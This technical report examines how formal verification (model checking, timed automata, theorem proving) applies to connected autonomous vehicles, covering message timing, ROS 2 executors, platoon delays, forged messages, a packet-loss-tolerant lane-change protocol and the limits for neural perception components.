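# Extending formal guarantees to learned components in connected autonomous vehicles

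## What a formal guarantee is, and where learned parts sit in a connected vehicle

A connected autonomous vehicle is a car that does some or all of its own driving and exchanges data by radio with other vehicles and roadside equipment. Formal methods are mathematical techniques for proving that a system meets its designers' requirements in every case a stated description allows, including untested ones. Engineers have long used them on microprocessors, communication protocols and control software, which people write as explicit rules. But a growing part of a vehicle's software consists of neural networks, whose behaviour comes from training on data instead. This report is about how far proofs about the written software still hold for a vehicle that also contains these learned components.

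### Model, property, assumptions

A formal guarantee is a statement proved true of every behaviour of a mathematical model, under stated assumptions. For example, two cars drive in one lane at the same speed v, and the car behind must keep a safe gap.

The model describes what each car can do. The leader may brake at any moment, at any rate up to B. The follower holds its speed for at most ρ seconds after that, then brakes at a rate of at least b until it stops. The property is that the gap never falls below 2 metres. Before it stops, the follower covers at most vρ + v²/(2b), while the leader covers at least v²/(2B). If the follower's brakes are no stronger than the leader's, the worst moment comes at the very end, and the property holds whenever the starting gap is at least

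d = 2 + vρ + v²/(2b) − v²/(2B).

At 30 metres per second (108 km/h), with a reaction time of half a second, b = 6 m/s² and B = 8 m/s², d is 35.75 metres. The formula covers infinitely many ways the leader could brake, which no amount of test driving could do.

The proof assumes that the numbers used in the calculation are right. It also assumes, which is easy to overlook, that the follower knows the true gap and the true speed. If the follower learns of the braking from a radio message that arrives 0.3 seconds late, the required gap grows to 44.75 metres. If worn tyres cut its braking to 4 m/s², it needs 73.25 metres. The perception software might also report a gap of 36 metres when the true gap is 30. In each case the proof is still correct, but it no longer applies to the car because one of its assumptions is false.

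Larger systems need a more uniform notation. *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues, 2026) describes the classical model, a transition system, which consists of a set of states, a set of starting states, the actions that lead from one state to another, and labels recording which basic facts are true in each state. A behaviour is a sequence of states. Properties are usually formulas in temporal logic, which adds words such as "always", "eventually" and "until" to ordinary logic. The gap requirement becomes "always (gap ≥ 2 m)". A variant, Signal Temporal Logic, handles real-valued quantities and clock intervals, so an engineer can also write "within half a second of the alarm, the brakes are on".

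### Safety and liveness

Lamport (1977), in *Proving the Correctness of Multiprocess Programs*, divided correctness requirements into two kinds. A safety property requires that something bad never happens, such as two cars coming too close. A liveness property requires that something good eventually happens, such as a protocol returning to its initial state or a car reaching its destination. A specification with only safety properties is too weak, because a car that never leaves its parking space would satisfy its collision requirements. Alpern and Schneider (1985), in *Defining Liveness*, showed that every property is the combination of a safety property and a liveness property.

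A finite recording can show that a car broke a safety property, for example by capturing an instant when the gap was 1.8 metres, but it cannot show that a car broke a pure liveness property, because the good event might still come. Engineers therefore often replace "eventually" with a deadline, which turns the requirement into a safety property.

### Two ways to prove it

Model checking automatically explores every reachable state of a model and either proves that a property holds or returns a counterexample, a run of the model that violates the property. Clarke, Emerson and Sifakis, in *Model Checking*, trace the field to work that Clarke and Emerson in the United States and Sifakis in France published independently in 1981. The method works on finite models or finite simplifications of infinite ones. In a separate Turing Award talk, also titled *Model Checking*, Clarke counts computer hardware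 and communication protocols among the method's successes.

A queue that holds at most two messages is small enough to explore by hand. One sender puts messages in and one receiver takes them out. The sender first checks that there is room, then writes in a separate step. A state records how many messages the queue holds and whether the sender has checked but not yet written. Following every possible step from an empty queue gives five states: zero, one or two messages with the sender idle, and zero or one message with the sender about to write. The dangerous state, a full queue with the sender about to write, is not among them, so the queue cannot overflow.

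If two components, such as a camera process and a radio process, share the queue and each uses the same check, the exploration finds twelve states, including one where the queue holds three messages. The shortest path to that state takes six steps. The camera process checks and writes, so the queue holds one message. The camera process then checks again, the radio process checks too, and both find room and write. On a test bench, this fault might appear once a month because it depends on exact timing. A model checker finds it every time and prints the six steps.

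In theorem proving, a person derives the property by logical argument instead of listing the states, and software checks each step. Lamport's example was a queue like this one, with room for any number b of messages. His proof uses an invariant, a statement that is true at the start and stays true after every step. Here the invariant is that the number of messages is never below 0 or above b. The same proof covers queues with room for two messages or two million. It also assumes that there is one sender and one receiver, and that reading or setting a counter is a single indivisible operation.

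A drawback of model checking is that the number of states multiplies with every component. In *Experiences from Large-Scale Model Checking*, Fritzsch, Schmid and Wagner (2020) checked the hand-written logic that switches a BMW vehicle control system between normal operation and its fallback modes, to show that it picks the right mode after any single or double failure. With 42 failure states, that meant checking 1,806 combinations on a model with 69 state variables. Full exploration ran out of memory or time on some combinations, so the team limited the search to runs of 70 steps and finished in about 30 hours on a 40-core machine. Each step stands for 10 milliseconds, so the result covers only the first 0.7 seconds after start-up. They argue that the system has settled by then but did not prove it, and they concede that the bound could make the result unsound. Their model also has all control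 units step at the same instant, which the real units do not do.

Theorem proving handles continuous motion better, but it requires expert labour and simpler models. Ishii (2026), in *Verifying Autoware Controller Node by Combining Model Verification and Runtime Monitoring*, studied the component of Autoware, an open-source driving system, that turns a planned path into steering and acceleration. The real control law was too awkward for the KeYmaera X proof assistant, so Ishii proved the properties of a simpler model that permits a range of steering and acceleration choices, then used simulated drives to measure how often the real code stayed within that range. With tolerances of 0.2 metres and 0.8 m/s, the code met all the model's conditions and reached its target point in 83.9% of the recorded stretches in a light simulator and 77.3% in a more detailed one. In every stretch where it met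 the conditions, it reached the target. The proof does not apply to the remaining stretches, so they are not necessarily failures. The liveness result establishes only that some sequence of control choices brings the car to the target, not that the car's actual choices will.

### The path from radio and sensors to the brakes

Most descriptions of a self-driving system follow the data through a chain of stages. Names vary, and some systems merge stages that others separate.

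| Stage | What it does | Usual form in 2025 and 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Sensors and radio | Cameras, radar, lidar (laser ranging) and satellite positioning measure the surroundings; the radio brings in messages | Hardware with hand-written drivers and protocols |
| Middleware | Carries data between software components, with queues in between | Hand-written |
| Perception | Finds vehicles, people and lanes in raw sensor data | Mostly learned |
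| Fusion | Merges several sensors and received messages into one picture | Mixed |
| Prediction and decision | Estimates where others will go and picks a path | Mixed, increasingly learned |
| Control | Computes steering, acceleration and braking | Mostly hand-written |

Autoware is built this way. According to Ishii, its modules exchange data through ROS 2, a widely used robotics middleware, and the vehicle's new position and speed then feed back into perception. The vehicle, sensors, software and surroundings therefore form a closed loop, in which an error in perception changes the braking, and the braking changes what the camera records next.

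The radio adds data that the car did not measure itself. The most common kind is the awareness message, a short broadcast in which a vehicle reports its position, speed and heading up to about ten times a second. The European version is the Cooperative Awareness Message, and the North American version is the Basic Safety Message. In the gap example, an awareness message from the leader gives the follower the leader's speed directly. The message is always slightly old on arrival, and its message age, the time between the measurement and the receiver's use of it, adds directly to ρ.

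An awareness message reports the sender's own state, but roadside equipment can also send a detector's conclusions about other road users. *Open Challenges in the Formal Verification of Autonomous Driving* (Burgio, Ferrando and Villani, 2024) describes a converted Citroën Mehari in Modena that combines its own cameras with data from cameras on poles along the street. The street cameras detect pedestrians and other vulnerable road users, predict their movements and stream the results to the car over 4G and 5G. Such detectors are mostly learned, so learned output can enter the car through the radio as well as through its own cameras. Burgio and colleagues add the commercial difficulty that carmakers buy many components from suppliers as sealed units and cannot inspect the inside.

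The table describes a modular system, but research has been moving away from that design. *AutoDrive-R²* (2025) credits UniAD, a 2023 system, as the first to join all the sub-tasks in one model, and is itself one of many successors. End-to-end networks go further and map sensor data directly to a planned path or to driving commands. The usual complaint about the modular chain, as *Continuous Actions from Discrete Minds* (2026) puts it, is that errors accumulate from module to module and that each module optimises for a different goal. The newest designs add language. *BLUE* (2026) describes a growing group of models that generate a description of the scene or a chain of reasoning before they produce a control output. These papers are evidence about research systems and do not establish what production cars run.

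### Where formal methods have been applied

*Revisiting Formal Methods for Autonomous Robots* (Azaiez, Anisi and colleagues, 2025) reviews 181 papers on robots and vehicles that move by themselves, selected from 20,764 search results covering 2007 to 2024. Model checking appears in 130 papers, runtime verification (checking a property while the system operates) in 24 and theorem proving in 18. Only 31 of the 181 apply a formal method to a learned component. The yearly number of such papers has risen since 2018 but was still at most six in 2024.

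The ranking of methods should be read with some caution. Azaiez and colleagues note that their search terms named those three methods, which favours them over others, and the search left out two large publication databases. The search is a less likely explanation for the small share of work on learned components, since it did not select for or against them.

*Formal Verification Techniques for Vision-Based Autonomous Systems* (Mitra, Păsăreanu and colleagues, 2025) covers only systems that perceive through cameras and neural networks. Its summary table lists several driving examples, including lane keeping and a small racing car, but an aircraft taxiing along a painted centre line appears repeatedly. That problem is convenient because there is one line to follow and little other traffic. The table includes no case study of cars exchanging messages.

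### Passing a guarantee from one part to the next

Nobody verifies a whole car in one proof, so the standard approach is assume-guarantee reasoning. Each component has a list of assumptions about its inputs and guarantees about its outputs, and the proofs can be combined when one component's guarantees cover the next one's assumptions. Burgio and colleagues recommend this method particularly for sealed components, because it doesn't require access to their internals. They also warn that it depends on accurate assumptions, which are hard to secure in practice.

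In the gap example, the message layer (the radio links, in-vehicle networks, middleware and queues) might guarantee that no awareness message is older than 0.1 seconds when the software uses it. The brake controller might assume that the gap it receives is within 1 metre of the truth. A proof has to connect that guarantee to that assumption. If hand-written code computes the gap by subtracting two reported positions, an engineer can work out the largest possible error from the position errors, the speeds and the message age. If that error is within 1 metre, the proof extends to the brake controller.

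If a neural network estimates the gap from a camera image, the engineer needs a statement such as "for every image of a car at this distance, the estimate is within 1 metre", but nobody can write down the set of images it refers to. Mitra and colleagues list the lack of a specification among the obstacles. Size is another, since these networks can have billions of parameters. In their lane-marking example, defining a marking by pixel colours is unrealistic, but it is easy to require that the estimated distance to the lane centre be close to the true distance. This requirement relates the network's output to the true distance but does not describe the image the network receives, so a proof about the network alone cannot establish it.

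The problem is harder with an end-to-end network, which may contain no gap estimate. *Vision-Language-Action Models for Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes such models as coupling perception, prediction and planning implicitly in one shared representation, though some of them still train with perception labels and may produce an estimate that an engineer can check. If a model produces no such estimate, the 1-metre assumption does not refer to any quantity inside the system. A proof about the message layer then holds only up to the network's input, unless someone can describe the driving commands that the network outputs.

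## Proving that messages arrive in order, in time or are safely missed

In a connected car, hand-written code carries data from the radio and sensors to the first neural network. Most proofs about this code concern timing, because a car must keep a larger gap when its messages are older.

### Adding clocks to the model

An ordinary transition system records the order of events but not the time between them. A timed automaton adds clocks, variables that all grow at the same rate. It consists of locations and edges between them. An edge can reset clocks to zero and can have a guard, a condition on the clocks that must hold before the automaton may take that edge. A location can have an invariant, which limits how long the automaton may stay there.

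Suppose a following car has to react when awareness messages from the leader stop. The automaton needs two locations, Fresh and Stale, and one clock x, which every arriving message resets to zero. Fresh has the invariant x ≤ 300 ms, and the edge from Fresh to Stale has the guard x ≥ 300 ms, so the automaton moves to Stale exactly 300 ms after the last message. In Stale, the car widens its gap until a new message takes the automaton back to Fresh.

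With clocks and counters, the usual requirements on messages become short formulas.

| Requirement | Property of the model |
|---|---|
| Order | Always: each delivered message has a higher sequence number than the one before |
| Delay | Always: a clock that starts when the sender releases a message reads at most D on delivery |
| Overflow | Always: the number of waiting messages is at most the size of the queue |
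| Loss | Always: if an expected message is missing, the receiver is in a safe mode within time T |

All four are safety properties. To model loss, an engineer adds an edge to the radio channel's model on which the message disappears. The model checker then explores both delivery and loss for every message, so the result covers every pattern of loss, including a jammer blocking every message. This requires no estimate of how likely a loss is.

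Clocks worsen state explosion, the growth in the number of states, by making that number infinite, since a clock can read 1.5 milliseconds, 1.51 or any value in between. UPPAAL, a widely used model checker for timed automata, makes the problem finite by handling ranges of clock readings instead of single values. A realistic car still has far too many combinations to check, so every study of this kind also leaves things out of its model.

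### Queues and timers inside the car

ROS 2, the middleware that Autoware uses, divides software into nodes. A node does its work in callbacks, functions that run when a message arrives or a timer fires. By default, ROS 2's scheduler, the executor, runs a node's callbacks one at a time and never interrupts one that has started. Messages wait in queues whose length the developer sets, but a timer's queue has a fixed length of one.

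Dust, Gu and colleagues built reusable timed automata for callbacks and executors in *Pattern-Based Verification of ROS 2 Nodes using UPPAAL*. Their models leave out message contents, reduce each queue to a counter, replace all other nodes with a list of message arrival times, and stop after a set time. These simplifications make the models small enough for UPPAAL to check whether a queue can overflow and to compute the longest time from a callback's release to its completion.

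In ROS 2 versions up to Dashing, the executor checks the timers after every callback. From Eloquent on, it collects everything that is ready, works through the whole batch, and only then checks the timers again. In one test, a node had six message callbacks and a timer that fired every 1.3 seconds. Each callback took half a second, which is slow but makes the sequence easy to follow. Six messages arrived at time zero, so the newer executor was busy with its first batch for 3 seconds. The timer fired at 1.3 seconds and filled the only place in its queue. When it fired again at 2.6 seconds, there was no room, and ROS 2 dropped that firing. In total, the timer fired six times but its callback ran only four times. With the older executor and the same messages, the callback ran all six times.

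UPPAAL also found the overflow in the model. In another test, no timer firings were lost, but the longest delay of one timer callback rose from 0.8 seconds with the older executor to 2.8 seconds with the newer one. A timing proof for one executor version therefore does not carry over to the next, even if the developer's code stays the same.

Dust and colleagues compared 34 worst-case delays from the models with delays from real runs, and 33 agreed. The exception was a timer callback with a measured delay of 0.9 seconds and a computed worst case of 1.0. The results differed because the model checker covered both possible orders of two events that can coincide, the timer firing and the executor picking its next callback, while the real run showed only one.

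Dust and colleagues point out that the delay query covers only callbacks that run, so an engineer has to check separately for overflow to find dropped ones. Their models also require fixed execution times and either a fixed period or a list of arrival times. Radio messages from a dozen surrounding cars have neither a fixed period nor a fixed list of arrival times, and a proof for one list doesn't cover another.

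A braking decision usually passes through several callbacks, so the delay that matters is the delay of the whole chain. A follow-up from the same group, *A model-based approach to automation of formal verification of ROS 2-based systems* (2025), models such chains with worst-case formulas that it takes from Teper and colleagues. Let S be the total execution time of all callbacks that share an executor. A sensor callback that runs with period T and takes time C contributes at most

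T − C + 2S,

and every later callback that a message triggers contributes at most 2S. With T = 100 ms, C = 5 ms and S = 20 ms, a chain of a sensor callback, a filter and an actuator callback can take 135 + 40 + 40 = 215 milliseconds. If each of the three needs 5 milliseconds of computing, the other 200 are waiting time. At 30 metres per second the car covers almost 6.5 metres in 215 milliseconds.

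The group applied the method to a benchmark that imitates Autoware's lidar processing and obtained upper bounds for four chains, including one from the front lidar to the component that estimates collisions. On a smaller example, its results matched those of Teper and colleagues. This shows that the automata encode the formulas correctly, but not that the formulas themselves are correct. The execution times are less reliable because they are the longest observed in recordings of the running system, and longer ones may be possible. The analysis also assumes that all callbacks run on one executor, though the group notes that real deployments may use several.

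### Varying delays between cars

The delay of each message between cars depends on distance, weather and radio traffic. In *Towards Formal Analysis of Vehicle Platoons Using Actor Model*, Sharifi, Khosravi and colleagues studied how these delays affect a platoon, a line of vehicles that follow a leader at short distances. They modelled each vehicle as an actor, an independent component that shares no memory with other actors and interacts with them only by sending messages. Each vehicle has a position, a speed and an acceleration.

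The leader follows the European rules for awareness messages. Ten times a second, it compares its current state with its last message. It sends a new message if it has moved 4 metres, its speed has changed by 0.5 m/s, or a second has passed. The standard also has a trigger for a 4-degree change of direction. A car at a steady 30 metres per second covers 4 metres in 0.13 seconds, but because the leader checks only every 0.1 seconds, it sends a message every 0.2 seconds. This interval adds to the age of the message, on top of any radio delay.

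On receiving a message, a follower sets its acceleration with the Intelligent Driver Model, a common formula for how cars follow one another:

acceleration = a [1 − (v/v₀)⁴ − (s\*/s)²].

Here v is the follower's speed, v₀ the speed it would choose on an empty road, a its maximum acceleration, s the current gap and s\* the desired gap, which grows with speed. The follower keeps the computed acceleration until the next message arrives.

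If each delay could be any whole number of milliseconds from 1 to 80, ten messages would allow about 10¹⁹ combinations. Sharifi and colleagues restrict each delay to either the shortest or the longest value, which leaves 1,024. They argue that the extreme gaps must occur at these delays, because the follower's acceleration, speed and position each change in only one direction between two messages. They ignore a term in s\* that depends on the speed difference between leader and follower, on the grounds that cars in a platoon drive at nearly the same speed.

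In the test, the platoon drives at 90 km/h with 15 metres between the leader and the first follower. The leader slows to 60 km/h for an obstacle and then returns to 90. The model checker found these distances between the two:

| Delay of each message | Smallest distance | Largest distance |
|---|---|---|
| Always 1 ms | 9 m | 66 m |
| Always 80 ms | 12 m | 64 m |
| Either, changing from message to message | 9 m | 75 m |

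Tests of only the two constant delays would have missed the 75-metre gap. The variation made no difference to the risk of a collision, though, since the smallest distance was also 9 metres with a constant short delay. Vehicles drive in platoons to save road space and fuel, and the extra distance reduces both savings.

Sharifi and colleagues acknowledge that these numbers are approximate. The model compares positions only when a car changes its acceleration, so it can miss a smaller gap between those moments. The ignored term also matters most while the leader is braking, when the two speeds differ and the gap is changing. In addition, every message in the model arrives within 80 milliseconds.

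### False messages and the sending algorithm

A message that arrives on time can also be false. In *Security-Minded Verification of Cooperative Awareness Messages*, Farrell, Bradbury and colleagues started from a list of possible attacks and chose forged messages and denial of service as the most important to verify against.

They tested the effect of forged messages on a convoy of three cars using SPIN, a model checker for protocols. Every three time steps, the leader picks a speed of 1, 3 or 5 and announces it. The last car copies the leader's speed, and the middle car drives at the average of the speeds that the other two report. SPIN confirmed that the cars never collide. When they added an attacker who can replace one message from the leader and one from the last car, SPIN found a crash. The attacker tells the middle car that the leader is driving at 1 when it is driving at 5. The middle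 car slows down, and the last car, still matching the leader, hits it from behind.

The last car crashes so easily because it has no sensors of its own in this model, and Farrell and colleagues suggest adding lidar data. They also concede that the three-car case is only one scenario and that they know of no systematic way to list the others.

To analyze denial of service, the team rewrote the sending algorithm in Dafny, a programming language whose tools prove that code meets the conditions written alongside it. They proved that the gap between consecutive messages is always at least the permitted minimum and at most one second. If that minimum is 100 milliseconds, the smallest allowed, a car takes between 6 and 60 seconds to send 60 messages. The proof held without any assumptions about the sensor readings, so an attacker who feeds the algorithm false readings can falsify the messages but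 cannot stop them from going out on time.

However, time in this proof is a variable that the routine itself advances, so the routine is never late. On a real computer, something has to trigger the routine. If a ROS 2 timer did this, an executor busy with other callbacks could skip the timer, as happened in the tests by Dust and colleagues. A car that relied on both results would also need a proof that the timer always runs on time.

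The receiving routine has a different problem, which is that its specification seems to be wrong. Dafny proved that the routine brakes exactly when some received message meets three conditions. The sender must be heading in a similar direction, and the message must be at most one second old unless the car's own sensors show that the sender is close. The time the car needs to stop, multiplied by a safety factor, must also be at most the time to collision. This comparison seems to be reversed in the paper, because a car needs to brake when stopping takes longer than the time it has left. The function for the time to collision also simplifies to the sum of the two cars' speeds, which is not a time. Dafny accepted all this because the code and its specification contain the same comparison. The proof shows that the two agree, but a person still has to check that the specification makes sense.

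Digital signatures solve part of the forgery problem. Each awareness message carries a signature and a certificate, which let a receiver check who signed the message and whether anyone has altered it since. A signature check cannot detect false contents in a validly signed message, which the European standards body ETSI lists as a separate threat.

Proofs about signatures and keys use specialised tools such as the Tamarin prover. In its usual setting, the attacker can read, block, replay and alter every message but cannot break the cryptography. Farrell and colleagues cite a Tamarin analysis of a revocation protocol for vehicle networks. Revocation withdraws a vehicle's certificate, for instance after a thief has copied the vehicle's key and can produce valid signatures. The analysis found a known functional error and a previously unknown authentication flaw.

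### How unreliable the radio is

3GPP, the organisation that standardises mobile networks, requires fully automated cooperative lane changes to have at most 0.01% packet errors and 10 milliseconds of delay. *A CAV Cooperative Lane Change Protocol With CTH Safety Guarantee* (Fan, Chen and colleagues, 2025) collects other teams' field trials that missed these targets by a wide margin.

| Trial | Result |
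|---|---|
| Two vehicles on a straight open road, clear line of sight, LTE radios | More than 10% of packets lost at 85 to 95 m |
| Same trial, line of sight blocked | All packets lost at some distances under 100 m |
| Two vehicles on city roads, LTE radios | More than 4% lost within 150 m |
| Test roads on a campus, several kinds of radio | Delays often above 100 ms |
| Highway with 5G roadside stations, switching between stations | Delay above 10 ms more than half the time, sometimes above 22 ms |

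Fan and colleagues chose these bad moments from each trial, rather than averages, to show that the requirement can fail. They are enough to limit what a proof covers, because an argument that assumes 0.01% packet errors does not apply to a car on that open road with another car 90 metres away. A blocked line of sight is also likely during a lane change, when a large vehicle can move between two others.

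### A lane change that tolerates any packet loss

Fan and colleagues responded by designing a protocol whose safety proof holds regardless of how many packets arrive. The protocol is designed for highways reserved for connected autonomous vehicles, where all cars normally drive at one set speed. One car, R, needs to move into the neighbouring lane. The nearest car ahead in that lane is the leader, L, and the nearest car behind or alongside is the follower, F.

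The protocol has to preserve a rule called constant time headway. A car at speed v must keep a distance of at least

d ≥ vΔ\*

from the car in front, where Δ\* is a fixed time. Fan and colleagues show how to choose it. Take the longest time any car needs for an emergency stop, and add the length of the longest vehicle divided by the lane's minimum speed. A follower that keeps this distance cannot hit the car in front, even if that car stops dead.

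In the simulations Δ\* is 6 seconds and the normal speed is 25 metres per second, so the rule requires a gap of 150 metres. At that speed, with the same half-second reaction time and braking rates as before, the gap formula for a leader with ordinary brakes gives 27.5 metres. The longer gap removes the need to know how hard the leader can brake, but a 10-kilometre lane then fits at most 66 cars.

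R first measures its distances to L and F, and then one of four cases applies.

| L ahead | F behind | What the cars do | Radio messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Far | Far | R changes lane at normal speed | None |
| Close | Far | R slows down, drops back from L, changes lane and speeds up again | None |
| Far | Close | R sends a request; F accepts and drops back; R changes lane at normal speed | Request and reply |
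| Close | Close | R sends a request; F replies and drops back; then R slows down too and changes lane | Request and reply |

"Far" has an exact meaning in each case. With the simulated values, R needs about 150 metres to each car if it keeps its speed, but about 351 metres to F, behind it, if it has to slow down. At the slower speed of 20 metres per second, R loses 5 metres to F every second while it drops back from L. R may have to drop back by as much as 150 metres, and another 150 must remain between R and F at the end. The other 51 metres cover the braking, the lane change and the return to normal speed.

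Lost packets are dangerous in such a protocol because one car may act on an agreement that the other never received. The protocol avoids this danger with leases, which are time limits included in the agreement from the start. Each car times its part on its own clock and returns to normal driving when the limit expires, without needing another message.

If R sends a request and the packet is lost, F drives on as before and R gives up after 0.1 seconds. If the request arrives but F's reply is lost, F has already begun to slow down. R again gives up after 0.1 seconds and stays in its lane. F completes its slowdown and then speeds up again by its own clock. This wastes time but never brings F too close to the car ahead, and the cars behind F match its speed using their own sensors. If both packets arrive, the reply specifies how long R should wait, so the cars need no further messages to finish.

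R also has to wait 89.7 seconds before it sends another request, so that two slowdowns never overlap. This allows for the longest possible manoeuvre, in which F starts right beside R and both have to slow down. F then needs 70 seconds to fall 351 metres behind at a speed difference of 5 metres per second. The protocol's formulas add the time for the remaining steps, including 0.1 seconds of waiting for a reply.

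To prove the protocol safe, Fan and colleagues modeled each car as a hybrid automaton, which extends a timed automaton by letting continuous variables follow equations of motion as well as clocks. They proved two properties that hold for every pattern of packet loss. First, any two cars in the target lane always satisfy the headway rule. Second, if R leaves its initial state while the other cars are in theirs, then within 89.7 seconds either all cars are back in their initial states, or R has completed the lane change and the others have returned to normal driving. Fan and colleagues call the second property liveness, but its deadline also makes it a safety property in Lamport's sense.

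The proof is a written argument by cases and depends on several timing conditions. For example, Δ\* must be longer than the slowest lane change, which takes 4.72 seconds in the simulations. The proof also depends on every car following the protocol and accelerating and braking as the model prescribes.

The theorem does not guarantee that R will ever change lanes. If 90% of packets are lost independently, a request and its reply both arrive in an average of 1 in 100 attempts. With 89.7 seconds between attempts, R can try seven times in ten minutes, which gives it about a 7% chance of success when the lane change requires messages. Fan and colleagues measured success rates in simulation, with 10 to 50 cars in the target lane and packet losses of 10%, 50% and 90%. Their protocol succeeded more often than both alternatives in all 27 settings, with median improvements of 67% and 62%. The comparison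 is not fully independent, because no published alternative guaranteed the headway rule under packet loss and the team had to adapt two older protocols itself.

The simulations also tested cars that do not hold their speeds exactly. Without disturbances, the headway never fell below 6 seconds, as the theorem requires. With speed errors of up to 2 metres per second, which the theorem does not cover, it fell to 2.24 seconds in the worst case, or 56 metres at normal speed. The long headway therefore left some room for error, though the theorem does not quantify it.

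### What the lane-change proof assumes

The theorem covers lost packets, but it assumes that a request and its reply together take much less than the 0.1 seconds that R waits. Delays measured in the campus trial were often longer than 0.1 seconds. A request that arrives that late would make F slow down after R has given up. By the protocol's formulas, F's manoeuvre lasts at most about 77 seconds, so it would still end before R may ask again, and only a delay of more than 12 seconds could make two slowdowns overlap. The theorem as stated still does not cover late packets. Receivers could discard them so that they count as lost, but then the two cars' clocks would have to agree closely, and R would rarely get a usable reply where long delays are common.

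The other large assumption is that each car can at some point identify L and F, or establish that there is no such car, and measure the distance to each. It must also be able to read the speed of the car in front instantly whenever it has a clear view. Fan and colleagues list laser, radar, ultrasonic sensors and computer vision for this task, with a human driver as the last resort. The theorem does not allow for error in the measured distance.

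Such an error can affect all four cases. When R sends a request, the packet contains R's measured distances, which F uses to work out how long to slow down. The packet can arrive at once, intact and correctly signed, and still contain a wrong distance. In the two cases without messages, safety depends on sensing alone. Fan and colleagues prove that R may change lane immediately if both neighbours are far away. If R's sensors miss a follower 80 metres behind, R wrongly applies this case and changes lane with a headway of 3.2 seconds instead of 6.

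## What checked messages do and do not tell a learned component

The lane-change protocol uses received distances in formulas, so an engineer can calculate how a wrong distance would affect the manoeuvre. A neural network passes received data through millions of learned weights, and no readable formula shows how an error in one input value affects the output. A proof about the message layer is useful for such a component only if someone can restate it as a condition on the network's input.

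### From message properties to input conditions

| Proved about the messages | Condition on the network's input | Left open |
|---|---|---|
| Order | Reports from one sender arrive in sequence | The time between reports, and the order across senders |
| Bounded age | Each report describes the world at most D seconds ago | How far things have moved since |
| Valid format and range | Each number lies within stated limits | Whether the numbers fit together or match the road |
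| Authenticated sender | The holder of a known key signed the data | Whether the data are true |

A network that estimates motion from several past reports depends on their order and the gaps between them. Two swapped reports, for example, make a car appear to move backwards. Yazgan, Abouelazm and Zöllner (2026), in *Temporal Residual Bottleneck for Robust Asynchronous Collaborative Perception*, give their network the age of each of the last four reports and mark the missing ones.

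A range check gives the most direct condition, since proofs about neural networks usually start from a set of permitted inputs. But this set is very wide. If the format allows any heading and any speed up to 70 m/s, a proof for the whole set must cover a car crossing a motorway sideways at 70 m/s. An engineer can narrow the set by also checking that successive positions agree with the reported speed.

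### Message age in metres

A car at a steady 30 m/s covers 3 metres in 0.1 seconds, so a report of that age is 3 metres out if the receiver uses it as it stands. The receiver can do much better by assuming that the car kept its reported speed. The remaining error comes from changes of speed or direction since the measurement. If the acceleration is at most a in any direction, the error after τ seconds is at most ½aτ². With a = 8 m/s²:

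| Message age | Error if used as it stands | Largest error if extrapolated |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 s | 3 m | 0.04 m |
| 0.3 s | 9 m | 0.36 m |
| 0.5 s | 15 m | 1 m |
| 1 s | 30 m | 4 m |

The last column assumes a perfect report. If the reported position can be wrong by e, the speed by u and the timestamp by δ, the limit for a car at speed v is about

e + uτ + vδ + ½aτ².

The brake controller in the gap example needed the gap to be accurate to within 1 metre. Suppose the positions of the two cars contribute a combined error of 0.5 metres, the leader's speed is accurate to 0.2 m/s, and the clocks agree to within 10 milliseconds. At 30 m/s and a message age of 0.1 seconds, the total gap error is 0.86 metres and the assumption holds, but at a message age of 0.3 seconds the error is 1.22 metres and the assumption fails.

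Clock error accounts for 0.3 metres of each total. A timestamp that is wrong by 0.1 seconds puts the estimate out by 3 metres, which cancels the benefit of extrapolating. The timestamp must also record when the sensor took its measurement. If the sender stamps the message on transmission, the calculated age omits the time spent processing the sensor data, which a proof about radio delay doesn't cover.

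Requirements for connected driving often limit the delay of each message, but the age of the newest data also depends on how often messages arrive. *Cooperative Safety Intelligence over V2X Networks* (2025), a survey, lists a maximum delay of 100 milliseconds for both emergency-vehicle and slow-vehicle warnings. Emergency-vehicle warnings must arrive at least ten times a second, and slow-vehicle warnings at least twice. Just before a new message arrives, the newest data can therefore be 0.2 seconds old for an emergency vehicle and 0.6 seconds old for a slow vehicle. The extrapolation error grows from 0.16 metres at 0.2 seconds to 1.44 metres at 0.6 seconds, and one lost slow-vehicle warning raises it to 4.84 metres.

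### Sharing detections, features or raw data

In cooperative perception, vehicles and roadside units share what their sensors observe, so that a car can detect a pedestrian hidden behind a bus. There are three ways to combine the data.

- In late fusion, each sender runs its own detector and transmits a list of objects, each with a box that gives its position, size and heading.
- In intermediate fusion, the sender transmits features, the grid of numbers that its network computes from the sensor data before it decides which objects are present.
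- In early fusion, the sender transmits raw sensor data, such as lidar points.

The age calculation works for late fusion if the sender includes each object's speed. A feature grid has no entry for speed. The receiver can shift and rotate the grid to allow for the sender's movement, but other cars in the grid have moved independently. Estimating where they are now usually takes another learned component. The proof that the message is at most 0.3 seconds old remains valid, but it no longer gives a limit in metres on how far each car has moved.

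Features are also large, so they take time to send. In tests over a link of 10 megabits per second, *VeriFuse* (2026) reports 16.8 megabytes per frame and a mean latency of 14 seconds for V2X-ViT, a widely tested intermediate-fusion network. VeriFuse itself sends lists of detections and adds small pieces of sensor evidence when its vision-language model has to resolve a disagreement. The link can carry the resulting 0.19 megabytes in about 0.15 seconds, but the mean latency is still 1.1 seconds, most of it computing time. A car at 30 m/s covers 33 metres in those 1.1 seconds. Checking a message's age on arrival does not count the computing time.

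### How delay changes detection accuracy

Experiments usually score detectors by average precision, which rises as a detector finds more of the real objects and reports fewer false ones. A detected box counts as correct if the area it shares with the true box, divided by the total area the two cover, reaches a threshold, usually 0.5 or 0.7. For a car 4.5 metres long, a box 0.8 metres too far back fails the 0.7 threshold, and one 1.6 metres too far back also fails the 0.5 threshold.

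*EgoRefine* (Kong, Zang and colleagues, 2026) compared methods on V2V4Real, a set of recordings from two connected cars on real roads. The scores below are on a scale of 0 to 100 and use the 0.7 threshold.

| Method | No delay | 100 ms | 200 ms | 400 ms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Receiver's own sensors only | 30.5 | 30.5 | 30.5 | 30.5 |
| V2X-ViT | 35.9 | 29.6 | 28.0 | 27.2 |
| TraF-Align | 44.1 | 40.0 | 39.5 | 38.5 |
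| EgoRefine | 47.5 | 43.2 | 42.9 | 41.8 |

With a delay of 100 milliseconds, V2X-ViT did worse than a car that ignored its partner. At 300 milliseconds, so did the other seven older methods in the comparison. Most of the loss came in the first 100 milliseconds, probably because a car travelling faster than 8 m/s moves more than 0.8 metres in that time, which is enough to miss the stricter threshold. At the looser threshold, V2X-ViT lost accuracy more gradually and stayed more accurate than the single car throughout.

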